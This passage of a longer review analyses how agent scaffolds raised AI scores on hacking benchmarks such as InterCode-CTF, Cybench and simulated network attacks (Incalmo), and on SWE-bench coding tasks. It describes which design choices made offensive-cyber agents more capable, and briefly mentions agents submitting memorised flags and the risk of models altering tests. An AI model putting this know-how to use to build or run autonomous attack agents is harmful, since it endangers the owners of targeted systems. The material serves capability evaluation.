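The nearest parallel to Project Naptime is the rise in scores on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 challenges that Yang and colleagues adapted from the high-school competition picoCTF. In 2023 they reported that an agent running on GPT-4 had solved 40 of them. In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81, after leaving some tasks out. In September 2024, Abramovich and colleagues reported 72 of 100 for EnIGMA, a scaffold with special tools for operating interactive programs. Three months later, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported 81 of 85 in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024). They used techniques that were already well known.

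The challenges are easy by professional standards. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in their paper on a harder benchmark, *Cybench*, point out that Yang's team needed 3.5 minutes on average to solve one. The early scores nevertheless shaped opinion about what the models could do. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, the strongest model could solve various entry-level hacking challenges through a command line, but all of them struggled with longer exploration and planning.

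### What Palisade changed

Turtayev and colleagues started from the original loop, in which the agent had ten steps and saw only its last five actions and their results, with at most 500 characters of each result. Before improving the loop, they measured how repeated attempts alone would affect the score on the 85 tasks they considered solvable.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved in ten attempts |
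|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40 of 85 | 53 of 85 |
| GPT-4o | 26 of 85 | 43 of 85 |
| o1-preview | 49 of 85 | not run, because of the cost |

GPT-4o solved 31% of the tasks in one attempt. If every task had been equally hard for it, ten attempts would have raised that to about 97%. It actually solved 51% in ten attempts, so this loop did not solve about half the tasks.

They then read the agent's logs and changed the scaffold in stages:

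1. **Full history.** The agent could now see everything it had done and up to 3,500 characters of each result.
2. **More steps.** They raised the limit from 10 to 12, because agents often found a flag and ran out of steps before submitting it.
3. **Installed tools.** They moved the agent to Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, and installed the programs and Python packages that the model had been trying to use.
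4. **Structured output.** This OpenAI feature holds GPT-4o's replies to a fixed format. It helped the model write valid commands and submit flags in the right form.
5. **Reasoning before each action.** Under this method, called ReAct, the model writes a thought about the latest result and then chooses a command. The first version, with GPT-4o and ten steps, completed 83% of the tasks.
6. **A planning step.** OpenAI's o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, wrote a plan before step 12, and GPT-4o did everything else. The limit rose to 30 steps.
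7. **Five attempts.** With five tries at each task, the final agent solved 81.

Several of these changes simply removed obstacles, such as a cut-off that could hide a flag further down a file. The planning step had a more mixed record, since an earlier agent that planned first and then acted, without the separate thoughts, beat the original loop but not ReAct.

Turtayev and colleagues also tried Tree of Thoughts on the tasks that remained unsolved. At each step, the agent proposed five actions, ran each in a fresh copy of the environment, and kept the two most promising. The method did no better than the simpler agent with repeated attempts.

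### Removing one component at a time

Turtayev and colleagues ran an ablation study, altering one thing at a time in the finished agent to find out which changes mattered.

| Change to the finished agent | Tasks solved (of 85) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – |
| GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-4o for thoughts and actions | 71 | 10 |
| Original command format in place of structured output | 73 | 8 |
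| 10 steps in place of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| No additional packages | 78 | 3 |
| 10-second limit on each command in place of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| Planning by GPT-4o in place of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |

Removing any single part of the scaffold lost at most eight tasks, while switching to a smaller model lost ten. This doesn't show that the scaffold mattered less than the model, because each row gives the loss when everything else stays in place, and one component can often make up for the absence of another. For example, an agent with 30 steps and a good record of its actions can recover from a missing plan.

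Turtayev and colleagues also never removed the reasoning before each action, the full history or the repeated attempts, which are some of the most likely causes of the higher score. GPT-4o solved 43 tasks with the original loop and ten attempts, 38 fewer than the finished agent, while the losses from removing structured output, extra steps, planning, packages and the longer time limit add up to only 21 tasks. The researchers call ReAct their most important improvement, but their evidence is the order in which the score rose during development.

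The eight-task loss from the original command format may also explain why GPT-4o did much worse than the older GPT-4 in the first table. If GPT-4o often wrote commands that the original scaffold could not read, its score of 26 tasks partly reflected its formatting. The differences of two or three tasks are too small to rank the remaining components, since Turtayev and colleagues report no reruns of the whole study.

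### From 29% to 95%

Turtayev and colleagues present their 95% beside DeepMind's 29%, but DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0, while they used GPT-4o with plans from o1-preview. Gemini 1.0 may simply have been weaker at this work. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), a thesis that reviews the early evaluations, puts Gemini Ultra only marginally ahead of Lemur-70B-Chat, an open model from Salesforce, on InterCode-CTF. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a significant increase in cyber capability over its predecessors, though it stayed below the level that Google's safety framework treats as critical.

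The task sets also differ. Palisade excluded fifteen tasks: twelve relied on internet resources that were no longer available, two required the model to look at images, and one had a flag that no longer matched the website it came from. Turtayev and colleagues say that DeepMind excluded the same fifteen and seven more. That would leave 78 tasks, but DeepMind's score covers 81, and Turtayev and colleagues do not explain the difference.

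Palisade's 95% falls to 81% if the excluded tasks count as failures. That is probably too harsh, since nobody could solve a task whose files had disappeared. But EnIGMA's 72% is out of all 100 tasks, so Palisade's fair margin over EnIGMA is between 9 percentage points and the 23 points separating the published scores. If EnIGMA solved none of the fifteen excluded tasks, it solved 85% of the rest.

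Some of Palisade's results by category come from very few tasks. The score in binary exploitation, the category closest to Meta's memory tests, rose from 0 of 4 to 1 of 1. Web exploitation had two tasks, and GPT-4 had already solved both in 2023.

Comparing a model with itself avoids most of these problems. GPT-4o went from 26 tasks to 43 with ten attempts and no other change. In the ablation, an agent that used only GPT-4o, including for planning, solved 79 tasks with just five attempts. Of the 53 tasks gained between 26 and 79, 17 can be attributed to repeated attempts and the other 36 to the new scaffold. GPT-4o's score thus rose from 31% to 93%, nearly as much as in the headline result.

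There is still some reason to discount the improvement. The formatting trouble probably lowered the starting score, and Turtayev and colleagues developed the agent by reading logs from the same tasks they scored it on. They installed the programs that the model had tried to use on those tasks. They describe no held-out set that would show how much of the improvement carried over to new challenges.

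Later accounts have blurred the comparison. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) correctly uses the GPT-4o-only result of 92% (Palisade rounds its percentages down), but compares it with "up to 40%" for GPT-4o in 2023. The 40% was GPT-4's score, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o until 2024.

### The same gain with a held-out test

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They used one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and started every experiment from the same simple scaffold. They removed ten InterCode-CTF tasks as unsolvable, used 54 of the remaining 90 for development, and reported scores on the other 36.

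With 20 steps and one attempt, the agent scored 0.58. Wei and colleagues then asked how much an attacker could improve it with eight hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 AI chip, which they estimated would cost under $36. The best method raised the score by more than 40%, to above 0.81. It had the model read the record of each failed attempt and rewrite the instructions for the next one. This worked better than simply repeating attempts and needed one extra model call per attempt.

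More attempts and more steps also helped, with diminishing returns. Long attempts often stalled because the agent kept repeating the same command. In another experiment, the model repeatedly redesigned its own workflow on the development tasks and found versions that scored higher in a single attempt, although scores varied widely along the way.

Wei and colleagues point out that results from repeated attempts don't apply to every kind of attack. An attacker with a copy of a program can start afresh as often as necessary, but one who guesses passwords on a live website may get only a few tries before the account locks. In that case, the one-attempt score is the relevant one.

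Evaluators have nevertheless allowed very different numbers of attempts. By Wei and colleagues' count, the *Cybench* evaluation allowed 3, OpenAI allowed 12 in its tests of o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic allowed 30 in its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and showing that it has stopped.

### Flags the model may have remembered

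Solutions to old competitions are widely available online, so a high score might come from memory. Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious when an agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, stuck on one task, produced flags from other tasks. In one case, an agent working on task 16 went to a web address that appears only in task 54 and submitted the flag it found there.

Turtayev and colleagues tested for contamination by telling the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks. It got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two steps, which they read as a sign that those tasks were simple, and two took longer. Even if all nine came from memory, the finished agent would still have solved 72 of the 85 tasks. But the test only detects memorized flags. A model might instead remember the method from a published solution, which would help it without showing up in the test. Turtayev and colleagues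 concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark but that the gains were still real. The large rise for GPT-4o supports the second conclusion, because the same model, with the same memory, solved only 26 tasks in the original loop.

New challenges give a better idea of how much contamination raises scores. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) ran two hacking scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, with three models in five competitions that were still in progress, so no solutions were available. The agents solved 6.3% of these challenges, compared with 14.4% of those in NYU CTF Bench, which come from New York University's competitions between 2017 and 2023. The live challenges may have been harder, so contamination may not explain the whole gap.

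In a second test, Lee and colleagues kept D-CIPHER's tools and budget the same but told it to use no prior knowledge of the particular challenge. Its score on the old collection fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, averaged over two models. The drop may overstate how much D-CIPHER relied on such knowledge, since the instruction might also discourage a model from using legitimate knowledge. Adding a web search tool nearly doubled D-CIPHER's score, partly because the agent fetched published solutions.

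### When a new scaffold lowered the score

Scaffolds have helped less, and less reliably, on harder challenges. *Cybench* contains 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. Zhang and colleagues ran two models in four scaffolds, with up to 15 steps, and counted the best of three attempts.

| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Structured: writes reflections, a plan, a thought and a log before each command | 17.5% | 17.5% |
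| Action only: writes just the command | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Pseudoterminal: types into a live terminal session | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Web search added to the structured version | 20.0% | 15.0% |

The live terminal lets an agent log in to another machine and stay there, or interrupt a program that is taking too long. It raised Claude's score but lowered GPT-4o's, because a command in a live terminal runs only when the model sends a newline character, the equivalent of pressing Enter. The logs show that Claude sent it every time, but GPT-4o often left it out. In one attempt, GPT-4o took eight more steps trying to work out why nothing was happening.

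A task that splits the flag into two pieces also shows how a scaffold can help. When GPT-4o had to reflect on each result, it identified the first piece as a fragment and looked for the rest. In the action-only version, which dropped that requirement, it submitted half a flag in all three attempts.

These differences amount to a few tasks. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so GPT-4o's fall from 17.5% to 10.0% means it solved four tasks instead of seven. Zhang and colleagues also recorded how long the fastest human team in each competition took to solve each challenge. Notably, without hints, neither model in any of the four scaffolds solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken the fastest team almost 25 hours.

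All four agents could take in only 6,000 tokens at a time and remember only their last three exchanges, much like the original InterCode loop. The results don't show whether a full history would have raised the best scores, so they may not be the limit of what scaffolds could do for the models of 2024.

*D-CIPHER* (2025) compares scaffolds and shows the same unevenness. The D-CIPHER scaffold divides the work among several agents. One explores the challenge and writes a prompt, a second plans, and others carry out individual tasks and report back. The scores below are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

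| Scaffold | NYU CTF Bench (200 tasks) | Cybench (40) | HackTheBox (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU's simple agent | 13.0% | 15.0% | 38.0% |
| EnIGMA | 13.5% | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| D-CIPHER | 19.0% | 22.5% | 44.0% |

With GPT-4o, the three scaffolds each scored 12.5% on Cybench and about 16% on HackTheBox. On NYU CTF Bench, removing the agent that writes the opening prompt raised Claude's score from 19.0% to 22.0% but lowered GPT-4o's from 10.5% to 9.5%.

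EnIGMA's apparent loss to the simple agent on HackTheBox is not a fair comparison, because EnIGMA's scores come from its own paper, while the D-CIPHER team reran the simple agent on newer versions of the models. In that rerun, the simple agent came close to EnIGMA on NYU CTF Bench, which suggests that later models achieved some of EnIGMA's gains without its better tools.

### Prizes for outside teams

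A single team may overlook an approach that another would try at once, so Petrov and Volkov, also of Palisade, opened two competitions to anyone with an AI agent. They held the first over 48 hours in March 2025 with the training company Hack The Box and offered a $7,500 prize pool. They chose 20 cryptography and reverse engineering challenges that an agent could solve on its own computer, and set the difficulty so that Palisade's agent would solve about half.

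It solved 14 challenges, as did one other entry. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19, and a fifth solved 18. The best agent came 20th among 403 registered teams, which put it in the top 5%. Only 158 teams solved any challenges, and among those it was in the top 13%.

The effort behind the entries varied widely. CAI, the best-placed agent, had a scaffold that its developers had spent about 500 hours on. Another participant spent 17 hours adapting EnIGMA and Claude Code, and also solved 19 challenges. Palisade's second entry was unmodified Claude Code with a prompt for hacking challenges, and it came 21st, one place behind CAI. Because so many agents solved 19, the ranking mostly reflected speed, and the challenges were too easy to show which scaffold was best.

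The second competition, Cyber Apocalypse, was much harder for the agents. It drew 8,129 teams and had 62 challenges, about two-thirds of which required agents to interact with outside machines.

| Agent | First competition (20 challenges) | Cyber Apocalypse (62 challenges) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 (20th place) | 20 (859th place) |
| Claude Code, run by Palisade | 19 (21st) | 5 (2,496th) |
| Palisade's agent from the InterCode work | 14 (66th) | 2 (3,199th) |

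Petrov and Volkov attribute their poor results to a scaffold that they had not designed to interact with external machines. The agent that had nearly completed InterCode-CTF thus solved 2 of 62 challenges, and a reader who saw only that score might have concluded that the model could not hack. CAI's placing also understates what it could do. According to *CAI* (2025), its developers' own account, it ranked 22nd after three hours, when they switched it off while the other teams continued for days.

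The results don't show how much of each score was due to the scaffold and how much to the model, because each team chose both. The entrants also weren't a fair sample of the field. Palisade invited nine start-ups that sell AI hacking tools, and none accepted. One other start-up, the one behind CAI, volunteered.

### From shell commands to high-level tasks

The largest jump came from changing the kind of action an agent could take. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated company networks, each with 22 to 50 computers and valuable data or machines as targets. An agent had five attempts of up to 75 minutes each, and succeeded if it reached at least one target in any attempt.

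The researchers first tried existing scaffolds, including the one from Meta's CyberSecEval 3 and an expert-written prompt with command-line access, on ten of the networks. Only the expert-written prompt reached any targets, and it did so in just two networks. Caldera, a conventional attack simulator with more than 1,000 prepared actions and no language model, also largely failed.

Singer and colleagues then built a scaffold, Incalmo, in which the model chooses among five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another computer, instead of writing individual commands. Separate programs carry out the tasks, and other components track what the agent has found and which routes remain open.

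Both scaffolds ran Claude Sonnet 4. The command-line scaffold reached at least one target in 3 of 40 networks, and Incalmo did in 37. Incalmo reached a target in all five attempts in 28 networks, and the command-line scaffold in none. Reaching one target is a generous standard, though, and Incalmo captured every target in only nine networks.

The gain held across models. Singer and colleagues ran Incalmo with ten models from three companies on the ten networks they had used to test the existing scaffolds, and each model succeeded in six to nine. Small models using Incalmo did better than large models using the command-line scaffold, which succeeded in two networks.

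When Singer and colleagues replaced the system's five high-level tasks with 19 low-level ones, none of the ten models succeeded in any of the ten networks. When they instead removed access to the record-keeping components, the models succeeded in one to five fewer networks.

It is debatable whether the 37 measures the model, because the programs that carry out the tasks are mostly ordinary software with a library of known flaws, and they contain much of the expertise. When Singer and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out every task itself, it failed in all three networks they tried. When they gave it one kind of task at a time and left the rest to the prepared programs, it could succeed in all three, depending on the task. Prepared actions without a capable planner were not enough either, since Caldera failed. The result is best read as the score of a combined system, and it is relevant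 to risk because an attacker could build the same combination. The simulated networks had no defenders and contained only known weaknesses, so the score is little evidence of how the system would perform against an actively defended network.

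## How much did scaffolds add to the early scores on SWE-bench?

Early scores on SWE-bench were even lower than those on Meta's exploitation tests. In October 2023, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues reported in *SWE-bench* that Claude 2, the best model they tested, solved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45 of 2,294. By mid-2025, an agent running on Claude Opus 4 had solved 73.2% of a vetted subset. The model, the scaffold and the set of tasks all changed between those two results.

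### How SWE-bench sets and marks its tasks

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They selected accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They ran the new tests on the code before and after each change, and kept a pull request as a task only if at least one test failed before the change and passed after it.

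The system being tested receives the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project as it stood before the repair. It must produce a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the original repair and passed after it, along with a median of 51 others that check whether earlier features still work. Every test must pass, and the system never sees the tests that came with the original repair.

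The human developers' repairs changed an average of 33 lines in 1.7 files. The projects average 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

Hidden tests can also reject a correct fix. Anthropic found cases where its model had solved the problem but not in the form the original tests expected. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, read all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of more self-contained bug fixes, and judged that 10% of the descriptions left out essential information, such as the exact wording of an error message. Another 4.3% contained the complete fix.

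OpenAI responded to such problems by releasing SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers, 93 in all, judged to have clear descriptions and fair tests (*UTBoost*, 2025). The strongest models now solve nearly all of these tasks. Liu and Han report in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 93% and 95% of 391 Verified tasks in each of three scaffolds.

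### One patch from retrieved files

No model in 2023 could read a whole project at once, so Jimenez and colleagues used a search program called BM25 to choose which files to show. It ranked the files by the words they shared with the issue, and the prompt included as many of the top files as would fit, along with the issue, some instructions and an example of a patch. The model wrote its patch in one reply. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), an audit of how such papers document their methods, confirms that there was no agent scaffold and only one patch per task.

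The search program often failed to find the files that the human developers had changed. Claude 2 did best with the shortest prompts, limited to 13,000 tokens, and in about 65% of tasks those prompts contained none of these files. With a limit of 50,000 tokens, the prompts included at least one of them in 58% of tasks, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. Jimenez and colleagues concluded that models had trouble finding the faulty code among so much irrelevant text.

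Better retrieval alone would not have fixed the low scores. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 only the files that the developers' fix had changed, it solved 4.8% of the tasks. When they cut those files down to the edited lines, with 15 lines on either side, it solved 5.9%.

Many answers were never tested because the patch format is strict about line numbers and surrounding text. Only 43% of Claude 2's patches and 27% of GPT-4 Turbo's could be applied to the code. Asking Claude 2 to write out the whole corrected file instead lowered its score from 4.8% to 2.2%. Human programmers rarely write patches by hand, because an editor or version-control program produces them from the finished change.

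The model also had no way to run the code, see an error or look at another file. Jimenez and colleagues wrote that models could resolve "only the simplest issues", but they described their experiments as the simplest possible baseline and encouraged others to try agents and tools. They were more careful than Meta, which drew a conclusion about real attackers from a similar test that allowed only one answer.

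### How SWE-agent works

Several of the same researchers took up their own suggestion the following spring in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024). They reasoned that programmers work in editors designed for people, and that a language model might need its own interface. A plain Linux command line (a shell) has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it gives no warning when a change breaks the program's syntax.

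Their scaffold adds a small set of commands to the shell. An attempt runs roughly like this:

1. **Search.** The model looks for a file name or a piece of text. The scaffold lists at most 50 matches. If there are more, it lists none and suggests a narrower query.
2. **View.** The model opens a file and sees up to 100 numbered lines, with a note of how many lie above and below. It can scroll or jump to a line.
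3. **Edit.** The model names a first and last line and supplies the replacement. The scaffold checks the syntax of the result. If the edit introduces a serious error, the scaffold discards it and shows the model what went wrong. Otherwise it displays the changed lines.
4. **Run.** The model runs the program or its tests through the shell. If a command prints nothing, the scaffold reports that it succeeded, so that the model does not have to guess.
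5. **Trim.** Before each new step, the scaffold reduces all but the last five results to one line each. The model's own thoughts and commands stay.
6. **Submit.** The model submits when it judges the repair complete. If the attempt costs more than $4, the scaffold submits whatever edits are in place.

GPT-4 Turbo usually began by searching for the faulty code or by writing a short script that reproduced the bug. From about the fifth step, it mostly alternated between editing and running code. Unlike Palisade, Yang and colleagues tuned their design on a separate development set.

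### What the interface added

Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks under four conditions. The shell-only scaffold followed the design of InterCode, an earlier benchmark of database and command-line tasks. The worked example, which the scaffold places in the prompt, shows how the commands are used.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved files, one patch | 2.67% (8 tasks) | $0.13 |
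| Shell only, no worked example | 7.33% (22) | $0.79 |
| Shell only, with worked example | 11.00% (33) | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent, with worked example | 18.00% (54) | $1.67 |

The full scaffold scored 15.3 points higher than the one-patch baseline. A shell for looking around and running code, together with a worked example, accounted for 8.3 of those points, and the special commands the work is known for accounted for the other 7.0.

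Yang and colleagues put the gain over the shell at 10.7 points, but in that comparison only SWE-agent had a worked example. The gain is 7.0 points when both have an example and 9.0 when neither does, since SWE-agent scored 16.3% without one. The special commands apparently helped more when the model had no example to copy.

With Yang and colleagues' scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.47% on the full benchmark. They compared this with the previous best of 3.8%, which Claude 3 Opus had scored. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 1.31% from retrieved files, so its score rose more than ninefold. As with Naptime's 0.24, comparing the new record with the old one doesn't show how much the scaffold improved a single model.

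They also altered one part of SWE-agent at a time.

| Change to SWE-agent | Lite tasks solved | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | – |
| No edit command | 10.3% | 7.7 |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% | 6.0 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | 5.3 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | 3.7 |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% | 3.0 |
| Full history of results | 15.0% | 3.0 |
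| No search commands | 15.7% | 2.3 |
| No worked example | 16.3% | 1.7 |

Without its edit command, SWE-agent did no better than a plain shell when the model had a worked example. The other commands helped little when the model could not edit code reliably. In a shell, GPT-4 Turbo had to rewrite entire files or use a search-and-replace program that is poorly suited to multi-line changes, and neither method showed the model the result.

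A badly designed search tool was worse than having no search tool. When the scaffold showed matches one at a time, as many text editors do, the model stepped through every match until it used up its budget or context window. It solved 12.0% of tasks this way, compared with 15.7% with no search commands.

Keeping the full history lowered the score by three points, although Palisade had listed a full history among its improvements to the InterCode agent. The tasks differ in that a hacking challenge can depend on a string the agent saw many steps ago, while old views of a source file go out of date as soon as the agent edits it.

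One percentage point on SWE-bench Lite is three tasks, so the smaller losses in the table are weak evidence. SWE-agent's average score varied little over six runs, but it often solved a task in one run and failed it in another.

Editing errors still caused some failures. In just over half of all attempts on the full benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo made at least one edit that the syntax check rejected. A model about to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one rejection. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the failed attempts by cause, and its labels matched theirs on 87% of a sample. In this classification, 23.4% of the failed attempts ended in a run of failed edits, and 52.0% produced a repair that was wrong or too narrow.

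SWE-agent multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score, but the model still failed 82% of the Lite tasks, which suggests a limit in the model itself, at least with this scaffold. Naptime, by contrast, had taken the same model to a perfect score on Meta's buffer-overflow tests. A larger budget would probably not have closed the gap, since 93% of the solved tasks finished within the budget. Successful attempts took a median of 12 steps and $1.21, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21 steps and $2.52.

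Scores also depended on the subset of tasks. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the full benchmark, 18.00% of Lite and, in figures that Xia and colleagues collected, 22.40% of Verified. An increase between a full-benchmark score and a Verified score can therefore come partly from easier or clearer tasks.

### Agentless: a fixed sequence instead of a loop

Within two months of SWE-agent, Xia and colleagues at the University of Illinois asked whether the loop was necessary. Their scaffold, Agentless, takes the model through a fixed series of questions, so the model never chooses what to do next.

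1. **Find the files.** The model reads the issue and the project's directory tree and names the files most likely to need changes. A second search, which compares the meaning of the issue with pieces of the code, adds candidates. Agentless keeps three files.
2. **Narrow the location.** The model sees only the headings of the classes and functions in those files and picks the relevant ones. It then reads these in full and names the places to edit. Agentless asks for the places four times, which gives four sets.
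3. **Write repairs.** For each set, the model writes ten candidate repairs, each as a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. **Write a test.** The model writes up to 40 scripts meant to reproduce the bug. Agentless runs them on the original code, discards those that fail to reproduce it, and keeps the most common of the rest.
5. **Choose.** Agentless runs the project's existing tests and the new script on all 40 candidates, filters out the worse ones and submits the repair that appears most often among those left.

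With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of Lite at an average cost of $0.70, while SWE-agent solved 18.3% at $2.53. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of scaffold design, lists their scores on Verified as 38.8% and 23.2%. AutoCodeRover, an agent with commands for searching code by class and function, scored 38.4%, so an agent working in a loop could come close to Agentless's fixed sequence of steps if it had suitable tools.

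Xia and colleagues offer three reasons why a simpler design could do better. Tools must be specified carefully, and a model wastes calls when it misuses them. A model that chooses its actions freely can wander, sometimes for 30 or 40 steps. The models of the time were also poor at recognising misleading results, so one early mistake could spoil every later step. SWE-agent's records fit this account, since its chance of a successful edit dropped sharply after a single failure. In Agentless, by contrast, a bad candidate doesn't affect the other 39.

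Those 40 candidates are also the main reason for caution about the comparison, because Agentless chooses among them before submitting one, while SWE-agent submits the result of a single attempt. Xia and colleagues found that Agentless solved 80 Lite tasks instead of 96 when it had only one candidate for each of the four sets of places. SWE-agent solved 55, so Agentless's lead shrank from 41 tasks to 25. They did not report a run with a single candidate, which would be the closest match to SWE-agent.

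Choosing well mattered as much as having many candidates. Agentless solved 77 tasks when it submitted the most common of its 40 candidates. Filtering with the project's existing tests raised this to 81, and adding scripts that the model had written raised it to 96. These scripts were unreliable, because Agentless obtained one for 213 tasks but the human developers' repair passed only 94 of them. At least one of the 40 candidates was right for 126 tasks, or 42%, which is in effect Agentless's pass@40 score.

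Even with all this internal work, Agentless used only about 78,000 tokens per task, compared with about 498,000 for SWE-agent, because it sends the model short, separate prompts instead of resending a growing history.

The 15.6-point gap on Verified also exaggerates what the fixed sequence achieved because Yang and colleagues had designed SWE-agent's commands around GPT-4 Turbo, and Xia and colleagues took SWE-agent's GPT-4o scores from published results without adapting it to the newer model. Agentless did worse than the best commercial agents on tasks whose descriptions gave no clue to the location of the fault, which Xia and colleagues attribute to the commercial agents' more elaborate search tools.

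The advantage faded with the next generation of models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless scored 50.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and a simple agent that Anthropic built for the same model scored 49.0%. Anthropic's agent chose its own actions and followed a single line of work.

### Newer models in the same scaffold

Anthropic published that agent in October 2024. It has a prompt, a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and editing files, and it runs until the model stops on its own or fills its 200,000-token context window. Anthropic built it on SWE-agent's code, and Guo and colleagues list it as "SWE-agent + tools", although its commands differ from those of the original 2024 SWE-agent.

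Its developers were as careful over details as Yang and colleagues had been. When the model lost track of which directory it was in, they made the editing tool require a file's full path. To edit a file, the model quotes the text to be replaced, and the tool makes the change only if that text occurs exactly once. But the developers let the model decide the order of its work. Anthropic reported that the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models and tried several solutions where the older ones repeated the same mistake. Xia and colleagues had found models lacking this ability a few months earlier.

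Guo and colleagues collected scores on Verified from leaderboards and published reports. The table keeps to models released by May 2025.

| Model | Shell only (mini-SWE-agent) | Anthropic's two tools | Other scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | – | SWE-agent 23.2%, AutoCodeRover 38.4%, Agentless 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | – | 49.0% | Agentless 50.8%, AutoCodeRover 51.8%, OpenHands 53.0%, PatchPilot 53.6% |
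| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | Anthropic's own best 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | OpenHands 70.4%, Anthropic's own best 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | – |

Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in the two-tool scaffold added 24.2 points in about seven months. For the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best and worst scaffolds in the table are 4.6 points apart. That gap is within the range of chance. Liu and Han cite ten reruns of one unchanged setup on Verified, with scores that varied by up to 6 points.

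Guo and colleagues give a much wider range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 33.6% with SWE-agent to 53.6% with PatchPilot, a scaffold with a more structured repair procedure. But the lower score came from the model's June 2024 version. Both the model and the scaffold changed between the 33.6% and 49.0% results, so the scaffold cannot account for all 20 points of the range.

In early 2024, a better scaffold raised scores more than a better model did. When models were given retrieved files and wrote a single patch, moving from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus raised the score on the full benchmark by only 1.8 points, from 1.96% to 3.79%. Running Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent added another 6.7 points. From late 2024, once scaffolds had a loop, a working editor and a way to run tests, most of the rise came from new models.

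These comparisons are uncontrolled. Guo and colleagues note that some entries differ in the amount of reasoning, retry budgets and other settings, so a newer model's gain may come partly from more computation per task. The later scores also depend on how strict the tests are. Opus 4's shell-only score fell from 67.6% to 50.6% when *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter ones. Some of the published fixes may also have been in the models' training data.

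### A scaffold with only a shell

The designers of SWE-agent removed nearly everything they had added in 2024 when they built mini-SWE-agent. According to Guo and colleagues, it is roughly 100 lines of Python. The model has one tool, which runs shell commands, and writes a thought before each command. There is no file viewer, search command, edit command or syntax check. Liu and Han explain that the scaffold also doesn't trim old results, so an attempt ends if its history outgrows the model's context window.

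This setup is close to the shell-only condition in which GPT-4 Turbo had solved 11% of Lite. With it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of Verified and Opus 4 solved 67.6%. The shell had not changed, so the newer models could evidently find code, make edits and recover from errors without special commands. Guo and colleagues describe a broader trend of developers training such skills into the models.

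The special tools still helped, but by less with each model. The two-tool scaffold led mini-SWE-agent by 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 with Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Opus 4. These are only three uncontrolled comparisons, but the decline fits what SWE-agent's ablations suggest. If an edit command mainly prevents mistakes, it helps less with a model that makes fewer of them. The Opus row in Guo and colleagues' table combines Opus 4 with its successor, Opus 4.5, so mini-SWE-agent's lead there over the two-tool scaffold, 76.8% to 73.2%, is not a like-for-like comparison.

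Because mini-SWE-agent is simple, it is convenient for comparing models under the same conditions. The "Bash Only" ranking on the SWE-bench website uses it to run every model in the same minimal loop. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an independent run of the benchmark, uses a similarly plain loop with a shell and a text editor. Epoch AI also instructs the model not to change the project's tests, because a model that reorganised them could change the code correctly and still fail the original tests.

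The success of mini-SWE-agent shows that a strong model needs little more than a loop and a shell to repair code, but a model's score can still depend heavily on its scaffold. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran OpenAI's o4-mini, at its low reasoning setting, on 50 Verified tasks in two scaffolds. The model solved 27 tasks in SWE-agent and three in a scaffold meant to work across many benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, solved none in SWE-agent, while the company's V3 solved 12. R1's score probably reflects how it worked with SWE-agent more than its ability to write code.

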